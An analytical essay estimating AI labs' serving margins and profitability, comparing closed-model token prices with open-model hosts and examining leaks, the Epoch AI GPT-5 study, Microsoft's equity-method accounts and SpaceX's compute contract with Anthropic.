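|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40 | $6.00 | 11.6¢ |
| Opus 5.5, Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20 | $3.00 | 7.1¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10 | $1.50 | 4.9¢ |
| Kimi K3, Doubleword | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15 | $2.25 | 6.8¢ |
| Kimi K3, Relace | $0.65 | $0.45 | $13 | $0.98 | 7.1¢ |

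On the programming job, Doubleword's price implies a margin of 63% for Fable 5.2, 25% for Opus 5.5 and −50% for Sonnet 5.5. Relace's lower price for the same open model implies margins of 84%, 67% and 35%. Independent hosts typically sold DeepSeek's V4 Pro for $1.74 and $3.48 in spring 2026. At those prices the job would cost $1.04, which implies nearly the same margins as Relace's price.

For the agent request, Fable's margin against Doubleword drops to 41% and Opus's to 4%, because most of the tokens are cached and Anthropic charges less for cached tokens than the Kimi hosts do. Relace is also no longer the cheaper host. A comparison of output prices alone, $40 against $15, would not show these changes.

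Sonnet is probably a smaller model than Kimi K3 and costs less to run, so its negative margin probably doesn't mean that Anthropic sells it at a loss.

### Do hosts charge what it costs them?

Hosts often seem to copy the developer's price rather than compete prices down to cost. In June 2026, TokenMonopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* listed 22 sellers of the model, including its developer, Moonshot. For the same monthly workload, seven hosts charged exactly what Moonshot did, eleven charged less and three charged more. The cheapest was 22% below Moonshot. Kimi K3 followed the same pattern. In late August, the comparison site modelcompare.dev showed Moonshot, Together AI and Fireworks AI all at $3 and $15, with Deep Infra exactly 5% lower. Companies with different chips, rents and software are unlikely to have identical costs.

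Hosts' prices for Kimi K3 varied more by 5 October, when *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) covered 26 hosts, with output as low as $9. Six weeks earlier, nearly every host had charged $15 for the same model. Competition seems to lower hosts' prices, but it takes months, and by then the developer may have released a newer model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October at $2 and $10, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

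A uniform price can also mean that there is no competition. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Fable 5.2 at Anthropic's own prices of $8 and $40. Customers can't find another company to run the model for less.

Benchmarks provide a rough check on hosts' prices. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200*, serving the model to agents at 50 tokens a second per user costs $0.12 per million tokens. If that figure averages over input and output, as SemiAnalysis' other agent figures do, the request in the table costs 1.7 cents to serve and sells for 6.8 cents. The benchmark uses the owner's cost of a chip. At August's on-demand rent, 3.6 times as high, the same request would cost 6.1 cents. Even if it keeps its chips busy all day, a host that rents them on demand therefore barely breaks even, while one that owns them may keep three quarters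 of its revenue.

The closed model's estimated margin depends heavily on which of those two costs is used. If Fable 5.2 costs as much to serve as Kimi K3 does on owned chips, its margin on the agent request is 85% rather than 41%.

Hosts may also sell below cost, which would make the closed lab's margin look too high. Fireworks AI, for example, has raised several rounds of venture capital and could spend some of it to win customers. A host with idle chips may also accept a price too low to cover the cost of the hardware. The cheapest listing is therefore a poor guide to cost, and it may also be for a worse service. One of the hosts with the lowest input prices for Kimi K3 took 58 seconds to start an answer and then produced 7 tokens a second, while Relace produced 150 tokens a second but was available only 90% of the time. A price near the middle of a large group of hosts is a safer guide,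 since most of them can't lose money on every sale for long.

Temporary discounts have misled people too. In spring 2026 DeepSeek sold V4 Pro's output for $0.87 per million tokens, and commentators compared that with the $25 Anthropic charged for Opus 4.7. On output alone, the comparison implies a margin of 97%. But $0.87 was a 75% discount, and the price was due to return to $3.48 at the end of May. The full price implies a margin of 86%, which quadruples the implied cost of serving Opus from about 3 cents per dollar of sales to 14.

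### Do the two models cost the same to run?

The comparison assumes that Kimi K3 is about the size of Anthropic's largest models, which SemiAnalysis' researchers believe but Anthropic has not confirmed. Even if the total sizes match, the costs could differ, because models vary in how many parameters they use for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 50 billion per token. A closed model that used a trillion would need about twenty times as much arithmetic per token, so V4 Pro's price would be almost useless for estimating that model's cost.

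How much the uncertainty matters depends on how wrong the match would have to be to change the conclusion. On the programming job, Anthropic would lose money on Fable 5.2 only if serving it cost more than 2.7 times Doubleword's price for Kimi K3. For Opus 5.5, the threshold is only 1.3 times that price. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that Fable's list price covers its serving cost, but weak evidence that Opus's does, unless the hosts are making large profits.

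Similar test results don't establish that two models are similar in size, because a lab with better data or training methods can get the same ability from a smaller model than a lab with worse ones. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 is competitive with Fable; Kimi K3 + Fable is SoTA* reports that the two models had different strengths on more than 1,000 agent tasks. Fireworks sells Kimi K3, so it has an interest in the result.

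If an open model is nearly as good, why do customers pay more for the closed one? Rolfes argues that they are paying to avoid failures. In Rolfes' example, an attempt at a business task costs 60 cents in tokens on Opus 4.8 and 13 cents on Meta's cheaper Muse Spark. Rolfes assumes that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, and that each failure wastes $17 of staff time. The average cost of a finished task is then

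(cost of an attempt + $17 × chance of failure) / chance of success

which comes to $2.56 for Opus and $5.83 for Muse Spark. The success rates are assumptions, but the example explains how a lab can charge several times a rival's price when its costs are no higher. It also suggests that the premium lasts only as long as the lead in reliability. By June 2026 some business customers were already resisting their bills and looking at open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

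### Discounts off the list price

Many customers pay less than the list price. Anthropic halves its prices for batch work, which can wait, so Opus 5.5 falls to $2 and $10. Doubleword also halves its Kimi K3 price for work that can wait 24 hours. The implied margin is therefore the same at batch prices as at standard prices, but comparing Anthropic's standard price with Doubleword's batch price would wrongly raise Fable's margin on the programming job from 63% to 81%.

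Volume discounts are harder to allow for, because Anthropic negotiates them case by case and doesn't publish them. They could be large, since Sacra reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and buyers of that size have bargaining power. If one of them paid 30% below list for Fable 5.2, the 63% margin would shrink to 46%.

Anthropic also charges 10% more to keep processing inside the United States, and twice as much for Fable 5.2's fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast. An outsider would need to know how much of each option Anthropic sells to calculate its average revenue per token, and the company doesn't publish that either.

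### Subscriptions and the subsidy argument

The most dramatic claims about losses concern flat-rate plans. The usual method is to take a subscriber's usage log, price every token at the metered rate, and divide by the monthly fee. *Vendor Playbook*, published by PromptKing, which sells software for controlling AI spending, put the "subscription subsidy gap" at 15 to 30 times. By that estimate, a $200 plan provides $3,000 to $6,000 of service a month.

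Subtracting a subscription's price from the list price of the tokens used gives the most revenue the lab could have forgone. The lab forgoes that much only if the subscriber would have bought as many tokens at metered prices. Suppose a subscriber on a $200 plan uses $4,000 worth of tokens at list prices, and serving them costs the lab a quarter of that, or $1,000. The lab loses $800 on this customer, not $3,800. If the customer would have spent only $300 at metered prices, the lab gave up $100 in sales by offering the plan.

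Heavy users are also the most likely to post their logs. If one customer on a $200 plan costs $1,000 to serve and nine others each use $200 worth of tokens at list prices, the ten together pay $2,000 and cost $1,450 to serve. The plan then has a serving margin of about 28%, even though one customer in ten costs five times the fee.

A price change in September 2026 shows how little the metered value has to do with cost. In *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026), a developer priced ten days of work in Claude Code, including 8,002 turns with Fable 5, at Anthropic's metered rates. Cached input made up 67% of the Fable bill. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and cut the price of cached input by 75%, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. At the new rates, the same Fable tokens would be worth half as much and the supposed subsidy would also have halved, even though the computation was the same.

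Subscribers did not get that discount, because they don't pay by the token. Two days after the release, some Max subscribers complained that they were using up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. By setting allowances, a lab can limit how much it spends on each subscriber without changing the fee.

The subsidy argument is stronger when chips are scarce. If a lab has no spare capacity, serving subscribers costs it sales to metered customers or forces it to rent more chips at short notice. To limit the problem, Anthropic planned to exclude automated and third-party use from subscription allowances starting on 15 June 2026, and to give subscribers a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* reports that the company paused the change just before it took effect. PromptKing had already described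 the gap as "now closed". The plan suggests that automated use was expensive enough to worry Anthropic, but it doesn't show how expensive it was.

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* goes further and claims that a lab effectively loses money on every complex query. Its evidence is mostly that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money overall, but training costs could explain those losses even if each query made a profit. The article also puts Anthropic's 2025 margin at about 40%, which is hard to reconcile with losing money on the kind of work Anthropic mainly sells.

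Subscriptions bring in 21% of Anthropic's revenue, so even a large error about them would affect only part of its business. Companies that sign up for its self-service enterprise plan pay metered rates for usage plus a fee for each seat (Sacra).

### What falling prices show

Anthropic's prices have fallen substantially. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1, which had already cut the price of cached input. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Anthropic also cancelled a scheduled increase in Sonnet 5's prices to $3 and $15.

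A price cut can come from cheaper serving, from a thinner margin, or from both. If m is the old serving margin, p the fractional fall in price and c the fractional fall in cost, then

new margin = 1 − (1 − m) × (1 − c) / (1 − p)

If a lab cuts the price of a model with a 60% margin by 20% and the cost of serving it stays the same, the margin falls to 50%. If the cost also falls by 20%, the margin stays at 60%, and if the cost halves, the margin rises to 75%. Costs sometimes fall that fast, as they did for GLM 5.3. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30% faster than its predecessor. If that came from getting 30% more tokens out of each chip, the cost per token would have fallen by 23%, enough to keep the margin above 60% after the price cut. But the extra speed may instead come from serving fewer users per chip, which raises the cost per token.

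Rolfes tried to separate the two explanations by comparing how fast prices and serving costs fall. Rolfes estimated that each generation of models cuts serving costs by a factor of two to three, so a fourfold price cut in one generation must be partly a subsidy. That reasoning is sound if the estimate is right and the cheaper model is as large as the old one. Rolfes then applied a single cost of $7 per million output tokens to every lab's models and concluded that Meta, which charged $4.25 for Muse Spark, had a margin of −65%. But independent hosts were selling DeepSeek V4 Pro's output for about $3.48, and they had no advertising business like Meta's to cover losses. Muse Spark may cost less to run than Rolfes assumed.

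The price per token can also be a poor measure of what customers pay. AllMind points out that recent Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones, so a 20% cut in the token price, made together with that change, would leave the text 4% more expensive. Token prices for Opus 5.5 are 20% lower than for Opus 5, but *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the saving per task is 40%, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The additional saving presumably came from using fewer tokens, which also reduces Anthropic's costs, and from a lower price for cached input, which doesn't reduce them by itself.

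Whether this is a price war depends partly on the definition. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them, according to Asianet Newsable. In July Rolfes thought the labs were dividing the market into a premium end and a cheap end, and gave a 70% chance that Anthropic would hold its price through August. A price cut of 15% or more on a flagship model by the end of August would have changed Rolfes' mind. Anthropic cut Fable's price for cached input the day after that deadline and its other prices in November.

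The effect on revenue was small at first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that new model pricing and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Without the reductions it would have reached about $17.6 billion, so they lowered third-quarter revenue by roughly 3% and growth from 52% to 47%. This assumes customers would have used Claude just as much at the old prices. Some probably used it more because it was cheaper, in which case Anthropic gave up less than $600 million.

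The amount is close to Anthropic's $567 million operating loss for the quarter, but the company blamed that loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Scarce chips put far more pressure on Anthropic's margin that quarter than lower prices did.

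Further price cuts will cost labs more if usage grows more slowly. Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic can offset falling prices if usage grows faster than prices fall. After a 20% price cut, a lab has to sell 25% more tokens to keep revenue level. If it started with a 60% serving margin and its cost per token hasn't changed, it has to sell 50% more to keep the same dollar profit after compute costs. The third quarter included only one month of Fable's cheaper cached input and none of the November cut, so the fourth quarter's accounts will be a better test.

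## Estimates assembled from leaks, news reports and other companies' filings

Chip speeds and token prices give the cost of a request. A lab's total costs also depend on how many people use its models for free, how much capacity it had to buy in a hurry, and how many staff it employs. Until the accounts came out in 2026, outsiders learned these totals only from leaks, well-connected reporters, and the filings of companies that supply or invest in the labs. The most thorough attempt to combine such sources was the January 2026 study of GPT-5 by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, written with the newsletter Exponential View.

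### The GPT-5 study

The researchers wanted to know whether a model earns back what it cost to develop. They had figures for OpenAI as a whole but not for individual models, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. This "GPT-5 bundle" includes older models, ChatGPT subscriptions and sales to developers.

OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. The researchers estimated revenue over the four months at about $6 billion, using an average of almost $1.5 billion a month. Half-year figures support the estimate. According to press reports, revenue was $4.3 billion in the first half and $13.1 billion for the year, which leaves $8.8 billion for the second half. At that rate, OpenAI would have taken in $6.1 billion over 127 of the second half's 184 days.

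For inference, the researchers started from a press report that OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was 33%. The other 67% of $13.1 billion is $8.8 billion, and they gave the GPT-5 period a part of it in proportion to revenue:

$8.8 billion × 6.1 / 13.1 = $4.1 billion

Networking and similar costs added $0.2 billion.

| GPT-5 bundle, August to December 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference and other computing | 4.3 |
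| Staff | 1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, offices and administration | 0.2 |
| Left before research and Microsoft's share | −0.1 |

Most of the staff cost is stock, of which OpenAI awarded employees $6 billion in 2025. The researchers assigned 42% of that to these months, because the workforce was growing, and then 40% of the result to running products rather than research. They chose 40% because inference used that share of compute, but they acknowledge that staff may not divide the same way. If the right share were 60%, the bundle would have lost $0.7 billion instead of $0.1 billion.

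They were least sure about their marketing estimate, which took the $300 million OpenAI reportedly spent in 2024 and scaled it up with revenue. A later report gave $2 billion for the first half of 2025 alone, but they suspected that this included the compute for free users, which they had already counted under inference.

The researchers tested how much such guesses matter with a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input from a range and recalculates the result. The estimated gross margin was 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%. The estimated operating margin before research was −5%, with an interval from −30% to 10%. Subtracting Microsoft's share of revenue, about 20% or $1.2 billion, would turn that near break-even into a clear loss.

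The first version of the study estimated a gross margin near 50%. On 6 March 2026, five weeks after publication, the researchers lowered the estimate to about 30%, citing new information and comments from people familiar with the matter. On $6 billion of revenue, this raised the estimated inference cost from about $3 billion to more than $4 billion. The researchers also stopped counting free users' compute as a marketing expense, which reduced the effect on operating margin.

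The original estimate lies outside the revised 90% interval. A Monte Carlo interval covers only the uncertainty that researchers put into it, and the main risk here was that the next leak would give a different total. The revised gross margin isn't independent evidence, because it is the reported 33% with some extra computing costs subtracted. The study's own contribution is its estimate of everything below gross profit on the income statement.

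Spreading inference costs in proportion to revenue could also mislead. Inference may have taken a smaller share of revenue than average in GPT-5's months if OpenAI was getting more efficient during the year, or a larger share if it was renting expensive extra servers to meet demand in the autumn.

Epoch AI had less reason than a lab to favour one answer, though it has commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and discloses them.

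### Did GPT-5 pay for its own research?

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute and $4.6 billion on staff. They counted only the spending between the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, in mid-April and that of GPT-5 in August, which they put at 35% of the year's total, or about $5 billion.

The 35% looks too high. The period covers 113 days, or 31% of the year, and most of them fall in the months before spending reached its average. If research spending grew 2.3-fold a year, as the researchers assumed, the share is about 29% and the bill is $4.3 billion. The conclusion still holds, because the bundle earned only about $2 billion in gross profit. That is roughly $500 million a month, so GPT-5 would have needed ten months as the leading model to repay $5 billion, rather than the four it had.

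Even with its successor, GPT-5.2, included, the series had earned only about $4 billion in gross profit by early March 2026, against development costs that the researchers put at more than $7 billion. At February's gross profit of $700 million a month, closing the gap would have taken about four more months.

This contradicts Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who have suggested that each model pays for itself. In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dubach traces Amodei's version to a conversation with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In Amodei's example, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million, so it is profitable on its own.

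The example, as Dubach gives it, omits the cost of serving customers. At the 30% gross margin estimated for GPT-5, sales of $200 million leave $60 million, which doesn't cover the $100 million training cost. The model would need sales of $333 million to break even, or $167 million at a 60% margin. Whether models pay for themselves therefore depends partly on serving margins. Both executives were raising money from investors who cared whether models did.

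The researchers raise a good objection to their own study, which is that research done for one model carries over to the next. Some of the $5 billion will help build GPT-6, so not all of it should be charged to GPT-5. If GPT-5 had used no earlier research, it would break even once 60% of the $5 billion was charged to later models. But GPT-5 did build on earlier research, including OpenAI's work on o1 and other reasoning models. If 40% of each model's research cost is charged to its successor, and the previous model's research cost half as much as GPT-5's, then GPT-5's share falls by $2 billion for the research later models use and rises by $1 billion for the research it used. That leaves $4 billion, still twice its gross profit.

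A lab can also make a model's cost look lower by counting only the training run that produced the released version. Epoch AI separated these final runs from the experiments that prepared for them in its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 cloud spending. Two people who accept the same figures may still disagree about whether a model was profitable if one counts only the final run and the other includes all the experiments.

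### Margins reported in the press

Most of the study's figures for OpenAI originally came from the technology news site The Information. In December 2025, the site reported that OpenAI's "compute margin" had reached about 70% in October, up from 52% at the end of 2024 and 35% in January 2024. Fortune (2025) described it as an internal figure for the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. It is a serving margin that excludes the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free.

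Two months later, Muppidi (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* that OpenAI's gross margin had fallen from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, when the company had forecast 46%. OpenAI had spent $8.4 billion on inference, $4.5 billion of it for paying users and $3.9 billion for free ones.

The two reports are compatible. Subtracting only the $4.5 billion from revenue of $13.1 billion leaves a margin of 66%, which fits a figure that rose from 52% to 70% during the year. Subtracting the full $8.4 billion leaves 36%, and other costs of revenue could account for the remaining three points. Since both reports came from the same news site, and perhaps from the same documents, their agreement doesn't show that the numbers were right.

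OpenAI spent $1.8 billion more on inference than the $6.6 billion it had forecast. The excess was 14% of revenue, close to the 13 points by which its margin fell short of the forecast. The company told potential investors that demand had been higher than expected and that it had to rent extra servers at on-demand rates. Muppidi also mentions reasoning models, which use more compute per answer, and the video generator Sora. Sora can't have been the main cause if Sevilla and colleagues are right that making videos with its second version cost about $250 million, a seventh of the overspending.

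Anthropic expected a gross margin of 40% for 2025. This was ten points below its earlier goal but far above its 2024 margin of −94%, when it spent $1.94 for each dollar of sales. Only OpenAI's margin worsened as more people used its services, though Muppidi writes that Anthropic's did too.

Labs' forecasts are much weaker evidence than reports of what they have already spent. *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, by The Decoder, compares three sets of OpenAI projections from 2025 and early 2026. The cash OpenAI expected to use up in 2028 rose from $11 billion to $47 billion and then to $85 billion. The first year OpenAI expected to take in more cash than it used slipped from 2029 to 2030. But the forecast for 2030 hardly changed, with about $40 billion coming in each time. A company seeking investment has an obvious interest in forecasting the same eventual payoff even when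 it expects to use much more cash first.

The timing of a leak can suggest who wanted it published. The 70% figure came out while OpenAI was discussing a funding round of up to $100 billion, and it left out nearly half of the inference bill. The 33% figure was unwelcome to OpenAI, which makes it somewhat more believable, though an investor negotiating the share price could have gained from it. In April 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed revenue targets and that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was worried about paying for future computing contracts. Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous". *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (om.co, 2026) argued that a remark like Friar's reaches a newspaper only if somebody wants it to, perhaps to delay the company's share sale. This guess about motive has no bearing on whether the remark was accurate.

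Reporters also depend on their source's definition of gross margin, so a leaked figure is of little use unless the leak also shows how the company booked the cost of serving free users. The Information found that some start-ups book part of their inference costs as marketing, which raises gross margin without changing the overall loss. If OpenAI had booked all its free users' compute that way, its gross margin would have been 63% instead of 33%.

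### A leaked cloud bill

In November 2025, a different set of documents suggested that OpenAI's finances were far worse. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reported what OpenAI had paid for inference on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the share of revenue it had paid to Microsoft.

| Period | Inference on Azure | Revenue share paid | Implied minimum revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
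| 2024 | $3.77 billion | $494 million | $2.47 billion |
| January to March 2025 | $2.08 billion | $206 million | $1.03 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $2.95 billion | $248 million | $1.24 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $3.65 billion | $411 million | $2.06 billion |
| First nine months of 2025 | $8.67 billion | $866 million | $4.33 billion |

The last column comes from a simple inference. If OpenAI gives Microsoft 20% of its revenue, its revenue is five times the payment:

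$866 million / 0.20 = $4.33 billion

On these figures, OpenAI spent $2 on inference for every dollar it earned, a serving margin of −100%. Zitron concluded that revenue might never support the cost of running large language models.

The revenue figure is a minimum because money also flowed the other way. Microsoft returned about 20% of what it earned from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, and the leaked payments were what remained after subtracting that (The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, citing TechCrunch). The correct formula is therefore

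revenue = (net payment + amount Microsoft returned) / 0.20

For the first half of 2025 the net payment was $455 million, which implies revenue of $2.27 billion, little more than half of the $4.3 billion in press reports. To close the gap, Microsoft would have had to return $405 million in those six months. The audited accounts later obtained by Where's Your Ed At, Zitron's newsletter, show only $303 million from Microsoft in the whole of 2025. Even if all of that was revenue share returned in the first half, the implied revenue is only $3.8 billion. Some of OpenAI's sales may have been exempt from the 20% share, or the two companies may have recorded payments at different times.

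Zitron acknowledged being unable to reconcile the figures and could not see how OpenAI would reach $13 billion in revenue for the year. OpenAI did reach it, so the revenue-share method was badly wrong in this case, although the payment figures it used may have been accurate.

The inference figures are also hard to reconcile with other reports. Zitron's total for nine months of 2025 is higher than Muppidi's $8.4 billion for the whole year. If the fourth quarter had only matched the third, the Azure bill for the year would have been $12.3 billion, almost 50% more than Muppidi's total. Zitron's figure for 2024 is nearly double the $2 billion that The Information reported for inference that year, and his figure for the first half of 2025 is double the $2.5 billion it reported as cost of revenue.

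A discrepancy that stays roughly the same size is more likely to come from different definitions than from a mistake. For the first half of 2025, free users may explain much of it. If the $2 billion marketing budget was mostly compute for free users, as Sevilla and colleagues suspected, adding it to the $2.5 billion brings the total to as much as $4.5 billion, not far from the $5.02 billion in Zitron's documents. But this can't explain the difference for the full year, because Muppidi's $8.4 billion already includes free users. Microsoft may bill any running of a trained model as inference, including OpenAI researchers' use of models to produce training data and test new models. OpenAI would have reason to book that use as research. Neither company has explained the difference.

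The estimated margin is lowest when a cost that may include research is compared with a revenue figure that is only a minimum. Comparing Zitron's inference cost for the first half of 2025 with the reported revenue of $4.3 billion, instead of the minimum, raises the margin from −121% to −17%.

Zitron did not reveal who supplied the documents, so outsiders can't judge the supplier's motive. He is a well-known critic of the AI industry who sells subscriptions to readers who share his view, which gave him an incentive to publish alarming numbers. But he discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, gave exact quarterly amounts that OpenAI or Microsoft could have denied, and included figures that conflicted with those amounts. Both companies declined to comment.

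### OpenAI's losses in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft is a public company, so it has to publish accounts, and its stake in OpenAI affects them. It uses the equity method, under which a company with a large minority stake in another reports its share of the other's profit or loss as its own. An outsider can reverse the calculation:

OpenAI's loss = Microsoft's share of the loss / Microsoft's ownership share

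Microsoft (2025) reported that its investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion between July and September 2025. The Deep Dive's *Microsoft Filing Implies $11.5B Loss For OpenAI* divided that by Microsoft's 27% stake to estimate that OpenAI lost $11.5 billion in the quarter. A Bernstein analyst estimated a loss of about $12 billion, using the $4.1 billion pre-tax loss that Microsoft recorded on the investment and a stake of 32.5% (Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*).

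The answers are close only by luck, as all four combinations show.

| Microsoft's loss on OpenAI | With a 27% stake | With a 32.5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, after tax | $11.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

The analyst used the right inputs. The difference between $4.1 billion and $3.1 billion is tax that Microsoft saved, which is unrelated to OpenAI's results. The 27% stake dates from OpenAI's reorganisation in October, after the quarter had ended. The Deep Dive's calculation used a loss and a stake that were both too small, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

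A quarter later the method stopped working altogether. Microsoft (2026) reported a net gain of $7.6 billion from OpenAI for October to December 2025. Dividing that by Microsoft's 27% stake would give OpenAI a quarterly profit of $28 billion, more than twice its revenue for the year. The gain came mainly from OpenAI's reorganisation. Microsoft's share of the company shrank, but the company's value had risen by more than enough to make up for it (om.co).

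Suppose an investor owns 30 of a lab's 100 shares, and the lab has net assets of $100 million, so the investor's part is $30 million. The lab then sells 20 new shares to others for $200 million. The investor's stake falls to 25%, but the lab's net assets rise to $300 million, so the investor's part is now $75 million and it books a gain of $45 million. If the lab also loses $40 million that quarter, the investor's part of the loss is $10 million and its net gain is $35 million. Dividing that net gain by 25% would suggest that the lab made $140 million, when it lost $40 million.

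The effect has since shrunk, but it is no more informative. For January to March 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a loss of $14 million from OpenAI. For July to September, it reported a gain of $207 million (Xinhua, *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct*, 2026). Taken at face value, these figures would mean that OpenAI was roughly breaking even in a year when it expected to use up $25 billion in cash.

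Microsoft was reluctant to publish any of this at first. Its annual report for the year to June 2025 put $4.7 billion of expenses under "other, net" without itemising them (Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*). When it recorded a $683 million loss for July to September 2024, it wrote only that the amount was "primarily" due to investments including OpenAI. Calcbench's *Microsoft and Its OpenAI Losses* (2025) points out that readers had to wait a year to learn that "primarily" meant almost all of it. Once the losses were large, Microsoft had a reason to report them separately, because excluding OpenAI raised its profit for July to September 2025 from $27.7 billion to $30.8 billion. It has continued to report OpenAI's effect separately in quarters when OpenAI improved its results.

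### Why a net loss says little about serving

Even a correctly derived net loss is a poor guide to what a lab spends on serving customers, because it can include non-cash losses on convertible notes and similar contracts. Such losses made up most of Anthropic's $104 billion loss.

The invented lab has $10 billion in revenue, a serving margin of 60% and an operating loss of $3 billion. Suppose it borrowed $1 billion when it was worth $10 billion, through notes that convert into a tenth of the company. If the company's value rises to $50 billion, the notes are worth $5 billion and the lab records a $4 billion loss. That raises its net loss to $7 billion, although its cost of serving customers hasn't changed. If the company's value had fallen instead, the lab would have recorded a gain.

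These charges can be larger than all the lab's other losses. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the charges reportedly made up half of OpenAI's net loss in the first half of 2025, and in the audited accounts for the full year they came to $41.55 billion, twice the operating loss. Microsoft's entry did not show how much of the $12 billion quarterly loss came from such charges.

Some readers still treated the loss as spending. Dubach cited the $11.5 billion loss estimate and wrote that OpenAI was "allegedly" paying about $5 to deliver each dollar of product. OpenAI was earning more than $1 billion a month, so delivery would have cost over $15 billion for the quarter. The leaked inference bill Zitron reported for the same three months was $3.65 billion, the highest figure anyone had published.

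A loss that the lab records on its notes is a gain for whoever holds them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites Amazon's quarterly report, which shows that Amazon raised the value of its private shareholdings by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of its Anthropic shares. Om.co gives Amazon's total pre-tax gain on Anthropic that quarter as $16.8 billion. Accounting rules require Amazon to report such changes, and increases raise its reported profit. The gain is good evidence of what investors would pay for a share of Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much it costs to run Claude.

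### What suppliers reveal

Computing contracts are more useful because they show actual costs. When the rocket and AI company SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026, it disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the amount, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

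Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported what Anthropic would pay if the deal ran for its planned three years. But either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so at any moment Anthropic is committed to paying only about $3.75 billion.

The contract also allows a rough estimate of the price per chip. Anthropic gets the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips, and there are about 730 hours in a month:

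$1.25 billion / (220,000 × 730 hours) = $7.78 per chip-hour

That is close to the on-demand rent for a B300 in August, although many of the chips in Colossus 1 are older and cheaper. The true price is lower, because the fee also covers capacity in a second data centre, Colossus 2. If that added another 220,000 chips, the price would be $3.89 per chip-hour. The filing disclosed the exact fee but not the number of chips, so outsiders still had to guess the price per chip-hour.

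The contract gives a rough minimum for serving costs, since The Deep Dive reports that most of the capacity was for Claude subscribers. If Anthropic paid the full fee from July to September, 22% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter went to this one supplier. To work out a margin, outsiders would have needed similar figures for every other supplier, and each supplier's split between training and serving.

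SpaceX had to describe its business to investors, but it also gained from describing this part of it, because a rival lab paying $15 billion a year was its best evidence that its AI spending could earn money. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* found that AI terms made up 47% of the prospectus's language about particular business segments, while the AI segment brought in less than 7% of revenue, not counting older advertising sales.

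Morningstar also reports that an earlier draft gave the cost of building the first parts of Colossus 2 as $2.7 million per megawatt, a figure SpaceX later removed. From this it calculates that the Anthropic contract would repay the cost of SpaceX's AI infrastructure in under a month. That is hard to believe, because at roughly 500 chips per megawatt, $2.7 million is $5,400 per chip, while owning and running a B200 costs about $15,000 a year on SemiAnalysis' figures. The $2.7 million probably covers buildings and power but not the chips, which are most of the expense.

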